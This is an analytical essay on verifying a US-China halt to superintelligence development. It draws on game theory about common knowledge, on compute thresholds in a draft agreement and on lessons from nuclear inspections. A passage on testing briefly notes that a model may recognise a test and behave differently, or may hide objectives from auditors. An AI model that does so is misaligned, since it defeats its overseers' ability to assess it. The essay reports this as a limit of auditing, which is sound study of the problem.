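Suppose that a joint halt makes sense only if no third country is close to superintelligence, and that only Washington can find out whether one is. Both governments initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a third country is close. If none is, Washington's computer sends a message to Beijing's. Beijing's computer automatically confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails. Each message fails with probability e, here 1 per cent. Racing is worth 0. Holding back is worth 1 if the rival also holds back and no third country is close, and −10 otherwise. With these payoffs, which are the harsher ones from the previous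 section measured relative to racing, a state needs to be 91 per cent confident that a halt will succeed before it holds back.

1. If Washington learns that a third country is close, it races and sends nothing.
2. If Beijing receives nothing, either a third country is close (20 per cent) or none is and the message failed (80 × 0.01 = 0.8 per cent). The chance that a third country is close is therefore 20/20.8, or 96 per cent. Beijing races.
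3. Suppose that Washington sends its message and gets no confirmation. Either the message failed, with probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that Washington's own message failed is e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), which is just over one half. If it did fail, Beijing has received nothing and is racing. Washington is less than 50 per cent confident, so it races.
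4. Suppose that Beijing gets the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. It faces the same odds. If its confirmation failed, Washington is in the position described in step 3 and is racing. Beijing races.

The same reasoning applies to every later confirmation. Both governments may know that no third country is close, know that the other knows, and have a dozen further levels of such knowledge, yet they still race as if no one had sent a message. A more reliable line doesn't help. If only one message in a million failed, silence would be much rarer, but a government that received no reply would still have two almost equally likely explanations for it.

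Rubinstein found the result hard to reconcile with how people behave. After 17 confirmations, most people would expect the other side to go ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work has suggested several reasons why they might be right. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that if sending or reading messages lowers players' payoffs, they don't keep up such long exchanges. Harvey Lederman argued that the problem comes from assuming that both players are perfectly rational and that this is common knowledge. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other would go ahead even against its own interest, the two can coordinate after a few messages. This is somewhat reassuring for diplomats, but a government that feared losing everything might be reluctant to rely on its rival being less than rational.

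The result also depends on the payoffs. The induction works only if a state will race when it thinks its rival is slightly less than 50 per cent likely to hold back. In the milder example, holding back is worth 8 more than racing if the rival also holds back and 1 less if it doesn't, so a state needs to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. If Washington hears nothing back, it still thinks it almost 50 per cent likely that its message arrived, so it can hold back. Beijing can do the same whenever it receives the message. Restraint then succeeds in 99 per cent of the cases where it makes sense, without any confirmation.

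### How much shared confidence is enough

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a weaker standard that suits states better. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. If p is 0.95, each of these beliefs can carry up to 5 per cent doubt.

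A fact is common p-belief if an event has happened that, whenever it happens, leaves everyone at least p confident that it has happened and at least p confident of the fact. Doubts don't build up from one level of belief about others' beliefs to the next, because every level rests on the same event. A long exchange of emails contains no such event. The government that sent the last unanswered message thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message was lost, and that doubt undermines all the levels below it.

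Fewer messages can therefore work better. Monderer and Samet found that the players in the email game can coordinate if the computers send no replies, as long as the first message is reliable enough. In the harsher example, Washington sends one message and expects no answer, so when none comes it is still 99 per cent confident that the message arrived, which is more than the 91 per cent it needs.

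A third party can do the same for both sides at once. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs the two players separately, and each notice may fail. The players can coordinate on the riskier but better choice as long as the failure rate, e, stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs. If an international inspectorate notified Washington and Beijing this way, a government that received its notice would assign probability 1 − e to its rival having received one too. Restraint could hold with almost one notice in eleven failing under the harsher payoffs, and with more than half failing under the milder ones.

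Morris and Shin report that in any game with a finite number of players and choices, players who can coordinate under common knowledge can nearly always coordinate under common p-belief with p close enough to one. For players who each decide for themselves, common p-belief is also necessary. The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. States in a trust dilemma do not need certainty, but they still need high confidence at every level if holding back alone would be a disaster.

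Some writers doubt that anyone ever has full common knowledge. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that it never occurs in the real world and matters less than people think. Lederman makes a similar case with two people looking at a toy boat whose mast is 300 centimetres tall. Each thinks the mast may look a centimetre shorter to the other, who may in turn think it looks a centimetre shorter still to the first. After 200 of these steps the height is down to 100 centimetres, so the two lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that, even though both can plainly see that it is. Daniel Immerman replies that the argument fails if the two people know that no boat in the shop has a mast of an intermediate height.

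Common p-belief makes most of this dispute irrelevant to governments, since none would race because the chain of "they know that we know" failed at its two-hundredth step. But Immerman's reply suggests that simple rules have an advantage. Two teams of inspectors may disagree slightly about how much computing a data centre has done, and near a numerical limit that could lead them to opposite conclusions about whether it has broken the rule. They are much less likely to disagree about whether its machines are switched off.

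Morris and Shin give another reason to prefer a simple rule. They consider a group whose members want their actions to match but can choose from a continuous range, such as every possible limit on training compute. The best choice for everyone depends on the circumstances. If the circumstances are common knowledge, the group can always settle on that choice. With common p-belief instead, however close p is to one, the only stable convention in their example is to do the same thing whatever the circumstances. A flat ban on building superintelligence may therefore be easier to sustain than a limit that changes with the evidence about risk.

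### Why one half matters

In the email game and a wider class of games, restraint becomes much harder to sustain once a state needs more than even odds that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. In a game with the same payoffs for both sides, game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. Restraint is risk-dominant in the milder example, and racing is in the harsher one.

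Carlsson and van Damme showed the importance of this line most generally in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In their model, each player observes the payoffs with a small error. As the errors shrink towards zero, rational players must make the risk-dominant choice, even if both would be better off making the other one.

Suppose each government has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is. Whatever its rival does, a government with a very low estimate races and one with a very high estimate holds back. Governments switch from racing to holding back at some estimate in between. A government exactly at the switching point thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it gives the rival even odds of holding back. It can be undecided only if it needs exactly even odds to hold back itself. Governments that need less confidence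 in their rival than that hold back, and those that need more confidence race. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture has the same result for two investors, who each invest only if their estimate of the return is above one half.

The table in the previous section shows the confidence that states need at different levels of risk, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The required confidence falls to one half when the risk of losing control is about 18 per cent. A leader who put the risk at 15 per cent would prefer joint restraint to winning alone, but would still need confidence above one half. The comparison is only approximate, because in that model a state facing a racing rival also races unless catastrophe is certain, whereas the argument about the switching point requires some governments to hold back against such a rival.

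Van Damme and Carlsson's players rely only on their private estimates. A public finding moves both governments' beliefs together and lets each see that the other's have moved. If it creates common p-belief with a high enough p, restraint is possible even where racing is risk-dominant. Private intelligence about the danger or the rival cannot do this, however accurate.

### How a small suspicion spreads

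In the cases so far, both governments have been sure of each other's motives. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied what happens when they aren't. Almost every government in their model would rather that neither side armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few would arm whatever the other did. Each government knows only its own type. They found that under some conditions an arms race is the only possible outcome, even though it is very unlikely that either government would arm regardless of what the other did.

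An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose building superintelligence brings a government a loss between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The loss includes the danger of losing control, so it is low for a government that doubts the danger. Building alone brings a gain of 0.05, and holding back while the rival builds brings a loss of 1.1. If the rival will build with probability q, a government does better to build when its own loss from building is below 0.05 + 1.05q.

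Five per cent of governments have costs below 0.05 and build whatever happens. The others know they have a 5 per cent chance of facing such a government, so those with costs of up to about 0.10 build as well. That raises the chance of facing a builder to about 10 per cent, so governments with costs of up to about 0.16 also build. By the fifteenth round every government builds, although 95 per cent of them would prefer that nobody did.

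Fear can spread like this only if there are governments at every level of reluctance. If 5 per cent of governments always built and all the rest had costs above 0.11, the fear would stop spreading at the first step.

Talk can also break the chain. Baliga and Sjöström show that if determined armers are rare enough, the two sides can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero by exchanging messages before they choose whether to arm. The messages carry no penalty and prove nothing, but they work because moderately suspicious governments have reason to identify themselves, so the rest no longer have to arm out of fear of them. Determined armers give the same reassurances as peaceful governments, so talk doesn't expose them, and a peaceful government still runs a small risk of being deceived.

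The dialogue between Washington and Beijing might therefore reduce the danger even without inspections, but only if each side thinks the other is very unlikely to be determined to race. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins SI wins" makes that harder for Beijing to believe, whatever he meant by SI.

### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Knowing more about a rival does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches this conclusion by modelling several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. If the AI does not work safely, it causes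 a disaster for everyone.

Suppose that two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each thinks a rival's success no better than a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team does best by choosing a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it by cutting corners. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent.

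Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager re-examined the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) and found that information can also reduce the danger. In their model, a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Rivals who learn that they are close still cut back on safety, but rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to take risks. Whether openness helps overall depends on whether rivals are more likely to learn that they are close or far apart.

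Neither model is a direct objection to the third premise, because in both every team is trying to build the technology, and teams can learn how capable their rivals are but not that they have stopped. But an inspector who checks whether a state has stopped is likely to see how far it had got. If inspections showed that the United States and China were nearly level and the agreement then collapsed, the new race could be more dangerous than the old one. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by reporting whether each state had complied but not how advanced its work was.

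### Events that both governments can see

Lewis's conditions help explain which kinds of event would bring states close to common knowledge. A joint inspection meets most of them. Officials from both countries stand in the same hall, look at the same machines, and see each other looking. Their leaders are not there, so the officials still have to inform them. If each team reports only to its own capital, neither leader can be sure what the other has heard. A single report, signed by both teams and delivered to both governments at a fixed time, avoids this problem.

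Exchanging declarations makes each state's claims common knowledge, but not whether they are complete. The exchange is more useful if inspectors can compare the sites with the declarations. If they find something a declaration omits, both governments already hold the document that the finding contradicts.

A public finding by a shared inspectorate reaches leaders, legislatures and allies at the same time, and each can see that the others have received it. The finding is only as convincing as the inspectorate, and accusations spread as easily as clearances. Secret intelligence may give one government better evidence than a public finding, but it can't create shared belief while it stays secret.

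The inspectorate also has to keep reporting, because a finding that a data centre was idle in March is weak evidence of what it is doing in June. A fixed timetable would help, because both governments would notice a missing report on the same day and know that the other had noticed. In the email game, by contrast, when no message arrives, each side is unsure what the other has seen.

The recent dealings between Washington and Beijing do not meet Lewis's requirement that people draw the same conclusions from an event. It is common knowledge that the two governments agreed to a dialogue in September 2026, but they gave it different names, and it is much less clear what each thinks the talks are about.

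With more than two states, it also matters who learns things together. The economist Michael Chwe modelled people who will join a revolt only if enough others do, and who know how willing their neighbours are. Suppose there are four people, and each will revolt if at least three do, counting themselves. If they are linked in a square, so that each talks to two neighbours, nobody revolts. Each knows that three people are willing, but not whether either neighbour knows it. If three of them talk to one another, those three revolt. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the email game, finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A network of two-way assurances between the United States, China and other countries with large computing industries may therefore achieve less than one meeting at which they all hear the same report.

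States can hold back without full common knowledge, but the more they fear losing, the better their inspections must be. Suppose Washington and Beijing each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other would build in secret. Under the milder payoffs, both would hold back without any inspections, since 70 per cent confidence is far more than they need. Under the harsher payoffs, they need 91 per cent confidence. If inspectors would catch a secret project half the time, a clean report reduces each side's suspicion from 30 per cent to 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent, which is still above the 9 per cent limit. The inspectors would have to catch more than three secret projects in four, and each government would have to know that the other had seen the same clean report.

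## Turning "no one is building superintelligence" into claims that can be checked

Inspectors who must catch three in four secret projects need to know what to look for, but no instrument can detect that superintelligence is being built. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test a system for that ability. A partly trained model is a very large file of numbers, and even its developers may not know what it will be able to do.

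Inspectors therefore have to look for observable signs that tend to accompany an attempt, such as large training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three complementary ways of verifying such claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. One example of a checkable claim, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is that certain chips are running only inference, not training. Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

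Broken down in this way, the rules that Scher and colleagues propose come to roughly five claims about each state:

1. It has registered every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.
2. No one has used registered chips for a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
3. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations used only approved methods.
4. No one is using existing models to do forbidden research.
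5. No one is doing forbidden research by other means.

Inspectors can check a claim about registered chips by visiting the building that houses them, but a single large cluster hidden elsewhere in the country would make the register incomplete. Even if all five claims were true, someone could still be building superintelligence by a method that nobody had thought to forbid.

### The thresholds in the draft agreement

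Training compute is the main stand-in because it is fairly easy to define and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

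The ban would cover training at a scale that existing models have already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about 4 × 10²⁴ for its successor DeepSeek-R1, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but no one could train another like them. The agreement limits further training separately because developers have published the parameters of many such models. No agreement could stop people from running their copies, but this limit might stop them from making large improvements.

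Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also wanted a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Those chips would need one to three weeks for a training run of 10²² operations and two to five years for one of 10²⁴, depending on how efficiently they ran. An owner who stays within the chip limit can therefore break the training limit only very slowly. But a count of chips shows only what a state could train, because the same cluster can serve a chatbot to millions of people or train a new model.

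### How a fixed threshold erodes

Governments fear what a system can do, which depends on more than the number of operations that went into it. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in

t = ln 100 / ln r years.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study, so the two figures may not be independent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that automating AI research could make progress faster still. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that automation raises the top of the range tenfold.

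| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Time until 10²² operations do the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

By then, a developer could use 16 unregistered chips to do in a few weeks what the agreement was meant to ban. Runs within the limit would catch up with existing models much sooner. The limit of 10²⁴ is a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, so if training efficiency triples each year, a run just within the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

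Researchers disagree about these rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and found faster improvement than earlier work, though the results were broadly consistent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated a smaller gain than Ho and others had in 2024, about 3,360-fold over a decade (an average of about 2.3 times a year) rather than 22,000-fold (about 2.7 times a year).

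The same paper finds that the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in ten years, less than the paper's expected 32-fold improvement from hardware over the same period. Slower progress at small scales would help inspectors, who worry most about small hidden clusters, but the draft's lower threshold is a million times larger than 10¹⁶, so the finding may not apply to the runs the draft governs.

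The draft agreement allows its limits to be lowered each time methods improve, but repeated reductions would eventually bring ordinary home computers under the limits. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Why the draft restricts research as well

If an agreement limits only chips and training, AI can continue to advance through better algorithms. The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It does the same for research on better AI chips and on training methods designed to avoid monitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

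Steady progress would give some warning that the limits were failing, but a single discovery might not. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to the 2024 study, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design to the transformer. All current leading models use deep learning, and a different approach might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly matter.

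Limits on chips would also miss much of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight chips is half the number an owner could keep unregistered, and 10²¹ operations is a tenth of the training compute at which monitoring starts. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

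A secret laboratory would still have trouble telling which of its ideas were good. People in the industry report that many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to test them. The ban might also deter most people from trying. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

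If research effort fell to 10 per cent of its original level and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold fall in the operations needed would take about 42 years, instead of 4.2 years at the original rate of threefold a year. This is probably too hopeful. The people who carried on might be the best funded, especially if a government was paying them, and one of them might find an advance as important as the transformer. The threat of prison would also not deter AI systems that did the research themselves.

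The restrictions would have drawbacks even if they worked. Officials would have to judge what a piece of research might lead to, which is hard to predict. Scher warns that governments could misuse the controls to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they see no other way to keep superintelligence from being built too early.

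### What tests of ability can show

A limit on what models can do would more directly address what governments fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors would learn that a model was dangerous only after it existed.

They might not discover it even then. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it has the ability, but if it fails, testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI auditing, argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model lacks hidden objectives or that its most dangerous abilities stay within bounds. It adds that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to establish this either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests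 that testing might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

Tests could be more useful as an alarm. If restrictions on compute and research are working, models should stop improving, so an unexplained improvement would give inspectors a reason to investigate. Inspectors could look for one using a scale of ability that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The leading models' scores on this scale had been rising by about 0.55 points a year, close to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

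However, a single overall score can understate how good a model is at one kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on one coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, and a model built for AI research might likewise be far better at that work than its overall score suggested. Outside evaluators also cannot test a model that they don't know exists.

### How much AI research AI systems do

Some proposals focus on the automation of AI research. If AI systems can design better successors, and those successors can do the same, progress could speed up greatly with little warning. The United States and China might be able to agree on this danger. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that a Chinese safety framework lists AI systems that improve themselves among its risks. The framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators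 no right to watch training. Under Amodei's proposed plan for American companies, extra checks would begin once a model showed specified dangerous abilities.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. This proposal is much milder than MIRI's ban and would restrict fewer people, but algorithms would keep improving until a developer reached the threshold. Its proponents are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

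The share of research done by AI is also hard to measure. A company could count lines of code, hours of work or completed experiments and get a different figure each time. No one could infer even from a high share how fast abilities were growing, because it is unclear, according to Fist and colleagues, how much automation will accelerate progress. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that companies publish information about automation trends. This information would help the public follow companies that cooperate, but a secret government project would publish nothing.

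### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Scher and colleagues note that building a leading language model today takes highly specialised hardware and is easy to distinguish from other activities, though they warn that this may change. The distinction is easy when the other activity is running a bank's computers, but inspectors would have to distinguish a superintelligence project from other AI work, which uses the same chips and many of the same methods.

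Even the difference between training a model and using one has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of work chips do when serving customers. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could in principle confine a data centre to inference. But a developer might produce the attempts at several such centres and adjust the model somewhere else. The draft settles the legal question by counting reinforcement learning as training, but that doesn't make it easier to detect.

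Models can also do better by working longer on each problem, as OpenAI's o-series showed, and this involves no training. Another gap is that the draft counts only operations that adjust a model's parameters, so on a literal reading a developer could use any amount of computing power to have an old model write training material for a new one. Inspectors would see the material for a monitored run, but Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to detect.

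Developers could also split a training run across many sites. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three months if the slow connections between them didn't reduce training speed. The chips would cost about $10 million. This would break the draft's rules, which count chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, but no single building would look suspicious. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 2,000 such sites to finish in the same time, and far more people might report it. Splitting up runs is therefore a serious threat to the draft's low limit, but a much smaller one to a limit near 10²⁶. The draft restricts research on decentralised training to keep such training from becoming easier.

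A model that can already do AI research is even harder to deal with, because its owner can use it for that research without a new training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer this way. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement came into force. A secret project could then work with a copy of the model and relatively few chips, without having to recruit experts, who are rare and might talk.

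Inspectors would have to check what work registered chips were being used for, and they could not see what happened on hidden ones. Scher suggests, among other things, preventing models that can do AI research from being built, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. These limits would have to be in place before the agreement is needed most, and a low score on any such test proves little. One advantage of automation, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

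The last difficulty is that a civilian project can turn into a forbidden one. A company might train a series of models to write software and design drugs, each somewhat more general than the one before. Its buildings, staff and electricity use would not have to change as it approached superintelligence, and the company itself might not recognise what it had built until after training. Katzke and Futerman's idea of restricting only projects aimed at superintelligence would require inspectors to judge the company's intentions.

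The draft avoids that judgement by presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. It allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but each exception above the limit brings back the problem of telling a useful system from a dangerous one. Under this presumption, a state can show that it isn't building superintelligence only by giving up every new general-purpose model above the limit, including many that it would have wanted and that might have been harmless. A government could sincerely prefer that no one build superintelligence and still refuse to give up those models.

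## How the absence of a weapons programme has been verified

Even if the rules about chips and training runs are clear, inspectors still have to show that nobody is secretly breaking them. Arms inspectors have had the same job for decades with nuclear, missile and biological weapons programmes, and their record is mixed.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

An inspection regime usually starts with a declaration, in which a state lists its relevant sites and materials. The declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed places to count, weigh and take samples. They can't prove completeness through any number of visits, because even one undeclared site would make the declaration incomplete, and it could be anywhere else in the country.

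*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how inspectors cope with this imbalance. Inspectors start with declarations, which contain a limited number of specific claims, and search separately for omissions and inconsistencies. When the total quantity of a key input is known, they also account for all of it, because whatever the declared activities have used up is not available for a secret one.

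Uranium shows how such accounting works. About 0.71 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the kind of atom that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount that is rich in U-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, and all the U-235 that went in must come out in one or the other. Suppose a state feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of U-235, and declares 5 kilograms of bomb material that is 90 per cent U-235. The bomb material contains 4.5 kilograms of U-235, so the remaining 995 kilograms must contain 2.6 kilograms, or 0.26 per cent. If they contain less, the state may have made more bomb material than it declared.

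However, if the plant's measurement of the depleted uranium is off by 0.05 percentage points, half a kilogram of U-235 appears to be missing, which is a ninth of the amount in the declared bomb material. Careless measurement of the waste can therefore produce the same discrepancy as a hidden stock of bomb fuel.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden project, and that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance each year of finding one if it exists. Before the first inspection, there is an 80 per cent chance that there is no project and a 4 per cent chance (20 × 0.2) that there is one but the inspectors will miss it. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden project falls to 4/84, or about 4.8 per cent. If they find nothing in the second year either, it falls to 0.8/80.8, or about 1 per cent.

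The second figure is correct only if the chance of missing a project in one year is independent of the chance in the other, which is often not the case. Inspectors who missed a project because it was deep underground, or because an official warned its staff before each visit, will probably miss it again for the same reason. Suppose that one hidden project in ten is impossible for the inspectors to find, and that they catch eight in nine of the others each year. Their chance of catching a project in the first year is still 80 per cent, and a clean year leaves a 4.8 per cent probability that a project exists. A second clean year lowers that probability to 2.7 per cent, but no number of further clean years can bring it below 2.4 per cent. To lower it further, the inspectors would need a method that fails for different reasons, such as interviewing staff.

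A state can also start a project after the inspectors have left. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this each year, the estimated probability that the state has a project never settles below about 1.3 per cent, even when the inspections are independent, and it rises back to about 6 per cent before each new report.

All these figures are low enough for the fearful states in the harsher example, which can tolerate a suspicion of about 9 per cent. But a government that starts with a suspicion of 50 per cent still has a suspicion of 17 per cent after one clean year, and needs a second clean year before it can hold back.

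Inspectors also raise false alarms. If they watch 1,000 sites, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of looking suspicious for innocent reasons, they can expect about ten false alarms a year, and a year with none would occur about once in 23,000 years. With the same 20 per cent chance of a real project, they can expect only 0.16 real alarms (0.2 × 0.8), so fewer than one alarm in sixty would be real.

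They therefore need a second check before they accuse anyone. If this check wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a hundred, false accusations fall to one every ten years. But if it also wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten, the yearly chance of catching a project drops from 80 to 72 per cent, and the suspicion that remains after a clean year rises from 4.8 to 6.5 per cent. Some alarms may be impossible to confirm or dismiss. Ifft (2014) warns in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that vague allegations from anonymous sources could be especially troublesome.

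### Detecting a violation in time

Total certainty is impossible, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI observed, so governments have to decide how much evasion would matter militarily. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States in the 1980s, gave the usual answer, which he called effective verification. By his definition, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

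Nitze applied this standard to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a speech that month, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he admitted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time could offer hope of ruling this out, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right. He argued that a few hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to fire them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing.

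People disagree about which violations are significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that secret Soviet gains were too small to matter, and counted the development of the SS-25 missile among the most serious violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the final judgement as essentially political, because leaders must decide whether uncertain evidence amounts to a violation and whether the risk is acceptable.

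Whether inspectors can meet Nitze's standard depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to reach the forbidden result once it starts to break the agreement. Detecting the violation and responding to it must together take less time than breakout. Suppose breakout takes twelve months, inspectors need a month to analyse what they find, and other governments need four months to respond. The inspectors then have seven months to come across the violation. They have only one month if breakout takes six, and no inspection schedule is fast enough if it takes less than five.

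A high yearly chance of detection can be misleading. If inspectors work at a steady rate and have an 80 per cent chance of finding a project within a year, they have a 61 per cent chance of finding it within seven months and about a 13 per cent chance of finding it within one month.

### Iraq, before 1991 and before 2003

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a research centre the inspectors were visiting. Ifft writes that inspectors discovered Iraq's extensive illegal work basically only because the war gave them access to its facilities.

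The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had little power to find out whether it was complete. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* describes how the cases of Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid some and, in the summer of 1991, secretly destroyed many others with no inspectors present and few usable records, so when it later said the weapons were gone, it could not prove it. Saddam Hussein also kept obstructing inspectors, which from outside was hard to distinguish from hiding weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, he did so because he feared the inspectors would expose his security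 services to foreign enemies.

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, although Scuds are large and the inspectors had unlimited access.

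A government that is 90 per cent sure a hidden programme exists, and thinks inspectors would find it only half the time, is still 82 per cent sure after they find nothing. If it attributes their failure to good concealment, it may lower its opinion of the inspectors and hardly change its mind about the programme. By 2003 the inspectors' findings in Iraq were common knowledge, because they had reported publicly to the Security Council, but the absence of weapons was not common knowledge because Washington did not believe the weapons were absent.

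### South Africa's missing bombs

South Africa secretly completed six nuclear bombs and made parts for a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered officials to dismantle them. By 6 September 1991 the state arms company had melted down all the bomb uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force ten days later. Its first declaration listed the uranium but not the bombs it had come from. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require South Africa to reveal a past weapons programme, so it could comply without disclosing the programme, which was what other governments most wanted to know about.

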